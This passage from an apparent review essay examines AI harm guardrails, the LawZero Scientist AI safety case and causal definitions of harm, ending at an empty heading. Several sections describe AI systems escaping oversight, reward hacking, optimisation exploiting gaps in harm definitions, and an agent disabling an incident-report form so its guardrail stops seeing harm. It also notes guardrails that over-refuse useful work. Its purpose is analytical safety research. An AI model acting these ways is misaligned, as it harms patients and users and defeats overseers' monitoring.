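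This is a good answer to the worry about incentives, but it does not prove that C is small, because dangerous predictors might share some feature that training favours for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues recognise this possibility, so their theorem requires a limit on C.

### Why the harm has to be hard to cause

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe psychological harm to many initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to harm each user gradually over a long time, with the predictor misjudging message after message as safe. Bengio and colleagues consider 100 users with 100 critical messages each, and assume that one predictor in 100 makes any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power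 of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

If the harm required only one such error, the same reasoning would give a share of one in 100. The theorem would still be true, but a bound of 1 per cent multiplied by C would offer little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

The safety case's other examples fit this restriction. One is escape from human oversight, where the system copies itself to an outside server, sets up channels that nobody audits, or persuades its operators to turn off monitoring. Another is a concentration of economic, computing or political resources in one actor beyond a specified level. Designers still have decisions to make, such as how much loss of oversight is "meaningful" and how many chatbot users have to suffer before the outcome counts as harm.

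Many everyday definitions of harm do not fit the theorem, because a single mistake may be enough to cause the harm. This is true of "a patient takes the wrong dose because of an answer" and of the injury in the hospital example. LawZero's own toxin example is a borderline case. With the 1 per cent baseline and a threshold of 1, the answer is released if the predictor makes one error, putting the risk at 2.5 per cent instead of 30. That is a large error, but Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how rare such errors are. A designer who wants the theorem's protection therefore has a reason to define harm as something large and drawn out. Preventing single accidents would then depend on the guardrail's ordinary accuracy.

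Even for large harms, the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ assumes that errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that has wrongly learned that flattery is harmless may pass all 10,000 flattering messages because of that one error. The share of predictors with this error could be closer to one in 100.

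An appendix makes the argument for rarity more precise. It treats each query as a direction in which a predictor can differ from the ideal posterior. If m of the d directions matter for the harm, and errors are equally likely in every direction, then those m directions contain on average m/d of the total squared error. A dangerous predictor needs a much larger share there, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as d grows. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can fail to hold if training hardly penalises errors in the harmful directions. They expect a mistaken belief that serves H to conflict with paraphrases, implications and contradictions elsewhere in the data, so training would penalise it. This is more convincing for toxins, where a mistaken belief would conflict with a lot of chemistry, than for the slow effects of flattery.

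Researchers have also long worried that a system might represent a danger internally without revealing it in its answers. In the Scientist AI design, a component called the *Explainer* proposes reasons in ordinary language. The predictor assigns probabilities to these reasons, and those probabilities affect how well it does in training, so a false explanation should make it less accurate. Bengio and colleagues admit that knowledge that cannot be put into words may stay hidden. They argue that, to cause H, such knowledge would still have to distort the risk estimates in a coordinated way, which training should rarely produce. This defence, too, covers only harm that requires many errors or very large ones.

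### What the safety case leaves out

The safety case addresses the risk that the predictor itself works towards harm. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, unless those errors happen to point in the same direction. For errors it does not cover, Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and more refusals. The safety case also excludes data or priors designed to push the system towards harm, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between predictors.

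The safety case also excludes deliberate misuse, although the user in the toxin example may well be attempting it. The guardrail may stop this user, but the theorem gives no assurance about an operator who turns the guardrail off or chooses an H that leaves out the harm he intends. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect that access will need to be restricted and regulated. For a public version, they suggest letting users ask only factual questions and none about how agents behave, because a user could get a recipe by asking what an expert chemist would do. A second copy of the system would filter out questions about how agents behave, along with any others likely to cause significant harm.

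Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would create many random networks, train some, and search for dangerous ones among those about equally close to the ideal posterior. Finding many would refute the claim, but the test could not prove it even if it found none. LawZero is still developing Scientist AI. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the funding, which is in Canadian dollars, will pay for more researchers and computing power.

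## Causal definitions of harm and the cases that test them

LawZero's designers mark harmful outcomes one by one, so their list covers only what they think of. With a general formula for harm, a guardrail could also assess outcomes that nobody listed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) each propose one. Both start from a long philosophical dispute about what it means to harm somebody, and the cases in that dispute are a good test of any formula.

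### Being worse off than otherwise

The most widely held view is the *counterfactual comparative account*. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends a version in which an event is harmful overall for a person if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world without the event. The closest possible world is roughly how things would have gone if the event had not happened and as little else as possible had been different. A fall that breaks a runner's leg harms her because without it she would still be running. The account also counts a loss as a harm when the person remains well off, as when a thief takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot.

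The account has a problem with cases where a second cause would have done the same damage, which philosophers call *preemption*. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. In an example by Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack. The rebels would have killed everyone there, so the account implies that the bombing harmed nobody.

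The account also counts too many things as harm. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him.

A third difficulty concerns people who would not otherwise exist. Suppose a couple conceive a child during an infection that leaves the child with a lifelong illness. If they had waited two months, they would have had a different child. The ill child's life is worth living, and she would never have existed if they had waited, so it is hard to say that waiting would have made her better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It also arises with large policies, which change who meets whom and therefore who is born.

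One response is to drop the comparison. Richens and colleagues quote a definition by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, under which people harm someone by causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This definition can cover the ill child but not the lottery winner, because having half a jackpot is not a bad state.

Bradley concluded in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) that philosophers should stop using the concept of harm. He thought the comparative account was the best one available, but that cases of preemption and failure to benefit refuted it, and no rival had won much support. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" of different ideas and said that "more well-behaved notions" should replace it. An engineer could follow this advice by specifying deaths, injuries and financial losses without mentioning harm, which is close to what LawZero's designers do.

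Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, tries to repair the account by focusing the comparison on the alternatives relevant to the situation. De Villiers-Botha, in a paper also titled *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that the problems of preemption and failure to benefit have the same root. Erik Carlson argues that the account cannot explain why harm matters to morality or to a person's own interests, and that treating harm as a contrast between alternatives does not help.

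Beckers and colleagues reply to Bradley that regulators already use the word "harm", so somebody has to define it. They also think philosophers lacked a precise theory of causation, which computer science can now supply.

### Harm against a default action

Both proposals use a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with an equation for how each one depends on its causes. Background factors, such as a patient's genes, cover everything else that affects the result. Once these are fixed, the equations determine all the variables. One can then change the action, keep the background factors the same, and calculate what would have happened to the same person.

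Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*, written ā. Let a be the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome and U the person's utility, a number for how good things are for them. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

summed over every outcome y* that the default action could have produced. For each one, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would have been no better off, and weights it by its probability given what actually happened. To get the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it, one averages h over the possible outcomes.

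Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. In their causal model, whether a patient is allergic is independent of whether they are robust enough to recover untreated.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
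|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If recovery has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The recovery rates are equal because treatment 2 saves more people but also kills some who would have lived. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause more harm if the benefit increases by the same amount.

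To change this, they subtract a penalty for harm from the utility, giving V = U − λh, where λ measures how averse the agent is to causing harm. With any positive λ, treatment 1 has the higher V. They also applied the method to trial data on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, with a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, while the dose that maximised V with λ set to 100 was 17.3 mg. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the effect.

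Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. Suppose an AI assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. It can multiply the stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return for certain. A risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the uncertainty. It prefers to change the stake or cancel. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, because the trade cannot leave the owner worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

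### Harm against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, d, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome has a utility below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition relies on Joseph Halpern's definition of *actual causation*. The ordinary test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Halpern's test also lets one hold other variables at their actual values while changing the action. This solves the Batman case, as the table shows (1 means yes and 0 means no).

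| Variable | What happened | No heart attack | No heart attack, K held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: Batman has a heart attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S: his heart stops (S = H) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: the cannonball hits him | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K: the cannonball kills him (C and not S) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: he dies (S or K) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column shows the ordinary test. Without the heart attack, the cannonball kills Batman, so the outcome is the same. But the cannonball did not in fact kill him, because he was already dead, so Halpern's test allows K to stay at 0. The last column shows that Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If being alive is better than being dead and d is the utility of being alive, both conditions hold and the heart attack harmed him.

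Under the default utility d, Batman doesn't harm Robin by not giving him the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect them, so d is his utility without them, and the outcome isn't below d. If Robin were Batman's caddy and got new clubs every season, d would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Likewise, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

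Beckers and colleagues also define *strict harm*, which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. In one example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence and injures him. Whether it strictly harmed him depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. If doing nothing is the only one, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the collision would have been worse. If the model also includes alerting Bob, and he is right that an alert would have let him avoid both the collision and the fence, the car strictly harmed him.

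*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures the amount of harm by subtracting the utility of what happened from the better outcome's utility or the default utility d, whichever is lower. It recalculates the harm from the two treatments with being cured as the default. Treatment 2 now harms 20 per cent of patients instead of 10, because the allergic reaction actually causes all of their deaths, even when the disease would have killed them anyway. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, since 20 per cent die after it and four in five of those would have survived with treatment 2.

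### What the user has to supply

Neither formula gives an answer until somebody fills in three things.

| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Equations and the probabilities of background factors; sometimes also which causal paths to count | Equations, the alternatives to consider, and variables that keep rival causes apart |
| Utility | How good each outcome is for the person, which may also depend on the action | How good each outcome is for the person |
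| Default | An action or policy | A level of utility |

Choosing the default action involves the most moral judgement. Suppose a patient dies after getting no treatment. Richens and colleagues consider a bystander with no duty of care, whose default is to do nothing, so the harm is zero. For a doctor who should have given treatment 1, the default is that treatment, which would have saved this patient with a probability of 0.6, so the expected harm is 0.6. The inaction and the death are the same in both cases. Only the duty differs, and it cannot be derived from the formula.

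The choice of default utility, d, can change a decision in the same way. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that has a 10 per cent risk of killing her and otherwise cures her completely. If d is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is better. If d is 0.5 because she has got used to the medicine, the medicine causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so the medicine is better.

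People can also compare an outcome with how things were before, as *What it means for an event to harm* proposes with its "historical baseline". The choice of baseline matters when a drug slows a progressive disease, because the patient ends up worse off than she was before but better off than she would have been without the drug.

Both groups regard the freedom to choose a default as an advantage, and neither offers a general method for choosing one. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about the default, for example over euthanasia for a patient in great pain. This is a fair defence of the formulas as a way to locate disagreements. But their success with the hard cases counts for less, because the user can often choose the default that gives the intuitive answer. The formulas also do not solve the problem of people who would not otherwise exist. Both compare outcomes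 for one person, so somebody would have to assign a utility to never existing.

### Objections from each side

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never cause harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero under the definition, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient by accident. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the natural one here is no treatment.

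But this reply makes no treatment the default, so a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues consider this unacceptable, because avoiding harm would favour letting half the patients die over giving patients treatment 2. The objection is strong against a rule that only minimises harm, but weaker against the penalised utility V, which also counts the lives that a treatment saves. Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so treating is better as long as λ is below 3.

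In preemption cases, the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives the same wrong answer as the comparative account. They handle such cases with a version that counts only the causal paths from action to outcome that the modeller chooses. Beckers and colleagues say that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers who study causal effects routinely make such choices, and that direct harm and total harm are different quantities.

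Their strongest counterexample to Beckers and colleagues involves a drowning soldier whose officer could swim out to save him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts the rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so most people would say that the officer did not harm him. But Halpern's test allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the death. The default utility must also be higher than the utility of being dead, because otherwise the sharpshooter would not have harmed the soldier either. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

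This is hard to fix because the same step produces the wrong answer about the officer and the right answer about Batman. Requiring strict harm does not help, because a rescue attempt would have led to the same death, not a worse outcome.

Harms that somebody else makes up for are another counterexample. Alice steals $100 from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $100. If the default is the money Bob started with, he ends up with no less than the default, so the theft does not count as harm. The full $100 counts as harm only if the default is at least $100 more than he ever had.

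Richens and colleagues also object that the definition is impractical for machine learning, because deciding whether an action was an actual cause can take time exponential in the number of variables, and some variables, such as a drug dose, are continuous. Beckers and colleagues accept the worst-case result but expect most models of harm to be small. They add that the ordinary test for a cause is often enough and much faster to compute. That may be true of a dispute over one car crash, but it is doubtful for a guardrail that has to check every action of a general-purpose agent.

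### Why data often cannot reveal the harm

A doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect trial shows only how many people recover in each group. In the two-treatment example, trials of both treatments would find 50 per cent recovery without treatment and 80 per cent with it, even though only one of the treatments kills people who would have lived without it.

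The trial does limit the share of patients a treatment could harm. Those patients would have recovered without it, so they are at most 50 per cent of the total, and they die with it, so they are at most 20 per cent. The true figure can lie anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit, which guarantees that an agent will not exceed its permitted ratio of harm to benefit. But this gives both treatments the same score of 0.2 and loses the distinction that the definition was meant to capture.

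Extra knowledge can narrow the range. If doctors knew that a treatment never makes anyone worse off, they would know the harm is zero, but that is what they are trying to find out. Knowing how the allergic reaction works would help more. A computer simulation avoids the problem because one can rerun the same case with the same background factors and a different action.

Beckers and colleagues summarise a dispute over this issue in precision medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients whenever the average effect is positive. Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients whom the treatment would harm. A practical advantage of the standard rule is that trials can measure everything it needs.

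Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including objectives learned from human feedback. For any such objective, under mild conditions, some change in the environment will lead an agent pursuing that objective to choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. This can happen even if the agent retrains in the new environment. The proof uses environments that produce identical statistics but differ in how much harm an action causes. An objective based on those statistics ranks actions the same way in each of these environments. The theorem shows that a harmful environment exists, but not how often agents would encounter one.

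### Harm as a yes-or-no event

Bengio and colleagues leave open which of these definitions to use. Their 2025 bound requires only that harm be a yes-or-no event, whose probability can be any function of the theory, the situation and the data. Beckers and colleagues' basic definition already gives a yes or no, but Richens and colleagues' gives an amount, so a designer would have to choose how large a loss counts as harm.

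This neutrality is useful because the proofs do not depend on philosophers agreeing on a definition, and designers can use different definitions in different fields. But designers must still choose a definition for each guardrail, and that choice can determine the result. The table gives the probability of harm in the two-treatment example under three definitions. The 46 per cent for no treatment comes from applying Beckers and colleagues' reasoning to that option too.

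| Definition of the harmful event | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| The patient dies but would have recovered untreated | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| The choice of treatment caused the death, with being cured as the default | 46% | 16% | 20% |

With a threshold of 18 per cent, the guardrail blocks all three options under the first definition, allows all three under the second, and allows only treatment 1 under the third. A yes-or-no event also leaves out benefits, so the guardrail cannot approve a risky treatment on the grounds that it saves many more people than it kills, unless the designer builds that trade-off into the event.

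Designers lose most of their flexibility in defining harm if they use the simplest form of the guardrail, where the probability of harm depends only on the next state. A dead patient is in the same state whether or not she would have recovered untreated, so this guardrail can use only the first definition. The other two require theories about what would have happened under a different action. As with the two readings of lost medical records, it may never be possible to tell from data which theory is right. A cautious guardrail may therefore keep blocking treatment 1 because of a harm that the treatment never causes.

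The no-answer baseline in LawZero's 2026 design does not solve this, because it compares only overall probabilities, as a trial compares two groups. If the event is the patient's death, recommending treatment 2 instead of giving no answer lowers the risk from 50 to 20 per cent. The guardrail therefore calculates no added risk, even though one in ten of all patients would have lived without the treatment but dies with it.

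This baseline can also miss harm in cases of preemption. Suppose a user asks for a poison recipe and will get it from another chatbot if this one refuses. Refusing barely changes the probability of a poisoning, so the guardrail releases the recipe. If the other chatbot has the same guardrail and predicts that this one will answer, it will release the recipe too.

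## What stays unprotected when the definition is wrong

Whichever definition of harm a designer chooses, a guardrail or verifier can limit only the probability of the event it describes. The people who rely on the system care about actual harm, H*. Any actual harm either counts under the definition or does not, so

P(H*) = P(H* and H) + P(H* and not H)

The first term on the right cannot exceed P(H), because harm that is both actual and specified is only part of all specified harm. Therefore

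P(H*) ≤ P(H) + P(H* and not H)

The last term is the probability of uncovered harm, which the guarantee does not limit. Suppose a verifier correctly proves that an action's P(H) is at most 0.001, but the action has a 0.02 probability of uncovered harm. The actual risk is then between 0.02 and 0.021. Proving a limit on P(H) that is ten times stricter lowers the maximum only to 0.0201. Neither a guardrail nor a verifier calculates the 0.02, because that would require the definition of H* that the designer failed to supply.

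### How a definition goes wrong

The simplest error is to leave something out, as the narrow hospital definition does with lost records. A definition can also fail when its wording is right but the system misinterprets it. If the specification covers harm to "patients" and the system applies the word only to people currently in a hospital bed, it will not count a deletion that ruins an outpatient's treatment as harm.

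A specification can also miss harm that happens after the period it covers. Suppose it covers the 30 days after an action, and a deleted scan leads to a missed cancer diagnosis a year later. The designer could extend the period, but a longer one weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.001, that bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. A designer who wants a strong guarantee therefore has a reason to keep the period short, which leaves later harms uncovered.

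The opposite error is a definition that counts too much as harm. If every change to a patient's file is a harm, the guardrail will stop an assistant from adding a newly discovered allergy, and that refusal may injure the patient. The inequality does not reveal this error, because uncovered harm can be zero while the guardrail refuses all useful work.

### Selection among permitted actions

The figure of 0.02 applies to a single action. An agent usually chooses among many, and how it chooses can make harm that the definition doesn't cover much more likely.

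Suppose the hospital asks an agent to cut storage costs. Every plan it considers has a P(H) of at most 0.001, so the guardrail permits them all. But 2 per cent of the plans delete scans that doctors will need, which the definition does not count as harm. These plans also save the most money, because they delete the most. An agent that picks a plan at random will cause uncovered harm 2 per cent of the time. An agent that compares n randomly drawn plans and picks the one that saves the most will cause it with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the n plans deletes needed scans.

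| Plans compared | Probability of specified harm | Probability of uncovered harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | at most 0.1% | 18% |
| 35 | at most 0.1% | 51% |
| 100 | at most 0.1% | 87% |

The guarantee holds in every row. To choose a harmful plan, the agent only has to be good at finding cheap ones. It does not need to want to do harm or know how the guardrail defines it. An auditor who checks permitted plans at random will find a problem in 2 per cent of them, however many plans the agent compares. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, because a correlation in ordinary data does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise what it stands for.

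The example depends on harmful plans being cheaper. If the savings were unrelated to lost scans, the best of 100 plans would still carry a 2 per cent risk, and if losing scans made a plan more expensive, selection would reduce the risk. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about proxies in general. Choosing the options with the highest proxy scores remains useful if extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme values of the true goal. As extreme errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful.

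Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the law to harm. A proxy may agree well with people's judgements of harm in normal situations but differ from them when a system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it constrains is good at planning.

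Some experimental evidence supports this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised an agent against a learned model of human preferences. The agent's score on that model kept rising, while its true performance rose and then fell. However, a second model standing in for human judgement measured the "true" performance, so applying the result to deployed systems requires a further inference.

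### What happens to attributes that nobody mentions

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that pursuing an incomplete objective can leave a person arbitrarily badly off. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot keeps raising its objective as far as those resources allow.

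According to the paper's first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

The second theorem says how bad this can get. Under two conditions, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any level one cares to name:

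- Any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. This is typical when each attribute becomes less valuable, or more expensive to increase, as there is more of it.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The result does not depend on the robot's algorithm. It also does not establish how long the decline takes, so it is less worrying for an agent that does one small job and stops.

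Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and cannot go below zero. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5. But if the objective contains only revenue and engagement, the system will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce the other two to zero. The objective rises from 2 to 14.1, while the designers' utility falls from 16 to 14.1. The loss is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero.

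The theorem is about an objective that a robot maximises, whereas a guardrail sets a limit, but the theorem still suggests what happens to attributes that neither covers. Suppose a guardrail in the same example keeps well-being at 5 or above. The system then ends at about 6.1, 6.1, 0 and 5, a total of 17.2, which is better than the starting point. So a partial definition of harm can be well worth having. But diversity still falls to zero, and well-being falls from 7 to the lowest value the guardrail allows.

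### When a proxy reverses the true order

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An agent that follows the proxy could then choose the policy that is worse under the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. Whenever it ranks one set of rooms above another, the higher-ranked set is worth at least as much to the owner.

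This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives them 0.5 and 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this problem. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the available policies include some policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. Under these assumptions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them treats all the policies as equally good. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not remove this restriction.

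A finite list of policies does help, because some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fills a small gap in this result, which holds only if the policies differ from one another in more than one dimension. It also shows that errors in a world model can cause the same kind of reversal even when the objective is exactly right, and that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. An agent's search can therefore exploit errors in the estimate of P(H) as well as in the definition of H.

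Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. One reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no agent would ever find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

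The strict theorem is less damaging for a guardrail than it looks, because an imperfect definition of harm can be a bad thing to minimise and still be a sound limit, provided that it errs on the broad side. Suppose H includes every actual harm and also some harmless edits to a log. One plan has a 0.1 per cent chance of injuring somebody, and another has a 5 per cent chance of making one of those edits. The definition wrongly ranks the first plan as safer. But a limit on P(H) still limits actual harm, because H includes all of it.

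### How much detail an objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how complete an objective is by the number of bits of information it contains about what its designers want. The paper considers a very capable agent that understands its environment and maximises a fixed objective based on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the result is catastrophic unless the objective contains an impractically large number of these bits, whether designers write it by hand or derive it from human feedback.

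Marklund and colleagues argue that only a capable agent can cause this kind of catastrophe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will just fall over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might change the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A guardrail is one way to limit what an agent can do, but whether it blocks the right actions still depends on the definition of harm.

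Even a small error in a reward can keep an agent from pursuing its goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent should pass through an intermediate state to reach a goal with a reward of M. The proxy reward wrongly gives the agent M/20 for each step it spends in the intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If M is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, going for the goal earns about 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore never goes for the goal.

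### Harm that occurred and harm that somebody recorded

If a guardrail learns about harm from a log, an agent can interfere with the log and cause harm that the guardrail doesn't cover. Bengio and colleagues describe how this could work in their 2025 paper on the bound. They divide the state of the world into a part that shows whether harm occurred and a part that contains everything else. The recorded value of H normally matches the first part, but a few hard-to-reach conditions in the second part may make it wrong. An agent that brings about one of these conditions can do harm that the log records as no harm. In the hospital, it might disable the form nurses use to report incidents.

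More data cannot prepare the guardrail for this. Suppose one theory predicts H = 1 when harm has occurred, another predicts H = 1 when somebody has recorded harm, and each starts with a weight of 50 per cent. As with the two readings of lost medical records, the weights stay equal as long as both theories predict the same entries.

Then the form fails, and an injury goes unrecorded. Suppose the theory about occurrence gave a missing entry a 1 per cent chance, and the theory about recording gave it 99 per cent. The weight of the first theory drops from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and a second unrecorded injury reduces it to about 0.01 per cent. Because the theory that defines harm correctly now has almost no weight, the guardrail comes to treat disabling the form as a way to prevent harm. The bound still holds, but it now limits the probability of recorded harm.

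Bengio and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If α is small enough, the set of plausible theories very probably contains both of these for as long as the form has worked, so the theory about occurrence can still block an action. This prevents a first act of tampering only if tampering itself is harm under that theory. Otherwise the agent could disable the form, which hurts nobody, and wait while ordinary injuries go unrecorded until the theory drops out of the set. Even if tampering does count as harm, the form can still break by accident, and the small α brings back overcaution.

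The 2026 Scientist AI design from Bengio and colleagues should be less vulnerable to misleading records. Its training dataset is fixed, so an agent cannot retrain the predictor by tampering with a log after deployment. It also keeps "the nurse reported no injury" separate from "no patient was injured", and the guardrail can estimate the probability of the second statement. But the design treats direct measurements as facts, so a faulty sensor could still mislead the system.

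### Several definitions, or a stricter one

Because a good specification is hard to write, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several, or a probability distribution over many. If an action has to pass all of them, a harm is left uncovered only when every specification misses it. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of harm and each of three specifications misses 200. If the misses are independent, all three miss only about 8 kinds, but if they miss the same kinds, 200 are still uncovered. Independence seems unlikely when the people writing them have read the same incident reports, or when language models trained on much the same text wrote the drafts. Even if the misses are independent, a capable agent may find the 8 kinds that remain. If the probability of violating each specification is limited to 0.001, the probability of violating at least one can be as high as 0.003.

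A distribution over specifications has the same weakness, because it cannot protect against a harm that none of them includes.

Another approach is to look for conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. If such a condition is sufficient, every harm involves a violation of it, so uncovered harm is zero. In the hospital, the agent might have permission to write only to its own temporary folder. It could not delete records, so nobody would need to decide which records matter, but it also could not do most of the work the hospital wants from it.

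The designer also has to be right that the condition is sufficient. If the temporary folder shares a disk with the records system, the agent could fill the disk and stop doctors from saving anything. A simple rule about permissions is often easier to check than a full definition of harm, but checking it still requires thinking about which harms are possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a related rule that requires the robot to leave unchanged every attribute its objective doesn't mention. If the objective is suitably chosen, any gain in it is then a real gain for the person. However, they admit that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

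They also consider letting a person revise the objective at regular intervals. If the robot may behave in any way that raises its objective, switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result, because it could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain. If the robot wastes no resources and the objective always contains the attributes that matter most at the time, each small step can improve the person's situation. But the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not obstruct the revisions. Regular revision could work for lost storage space or poor recommendations, but it is much less useful against harm that nobody can reverse.

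### Taking away the pressure to optimise

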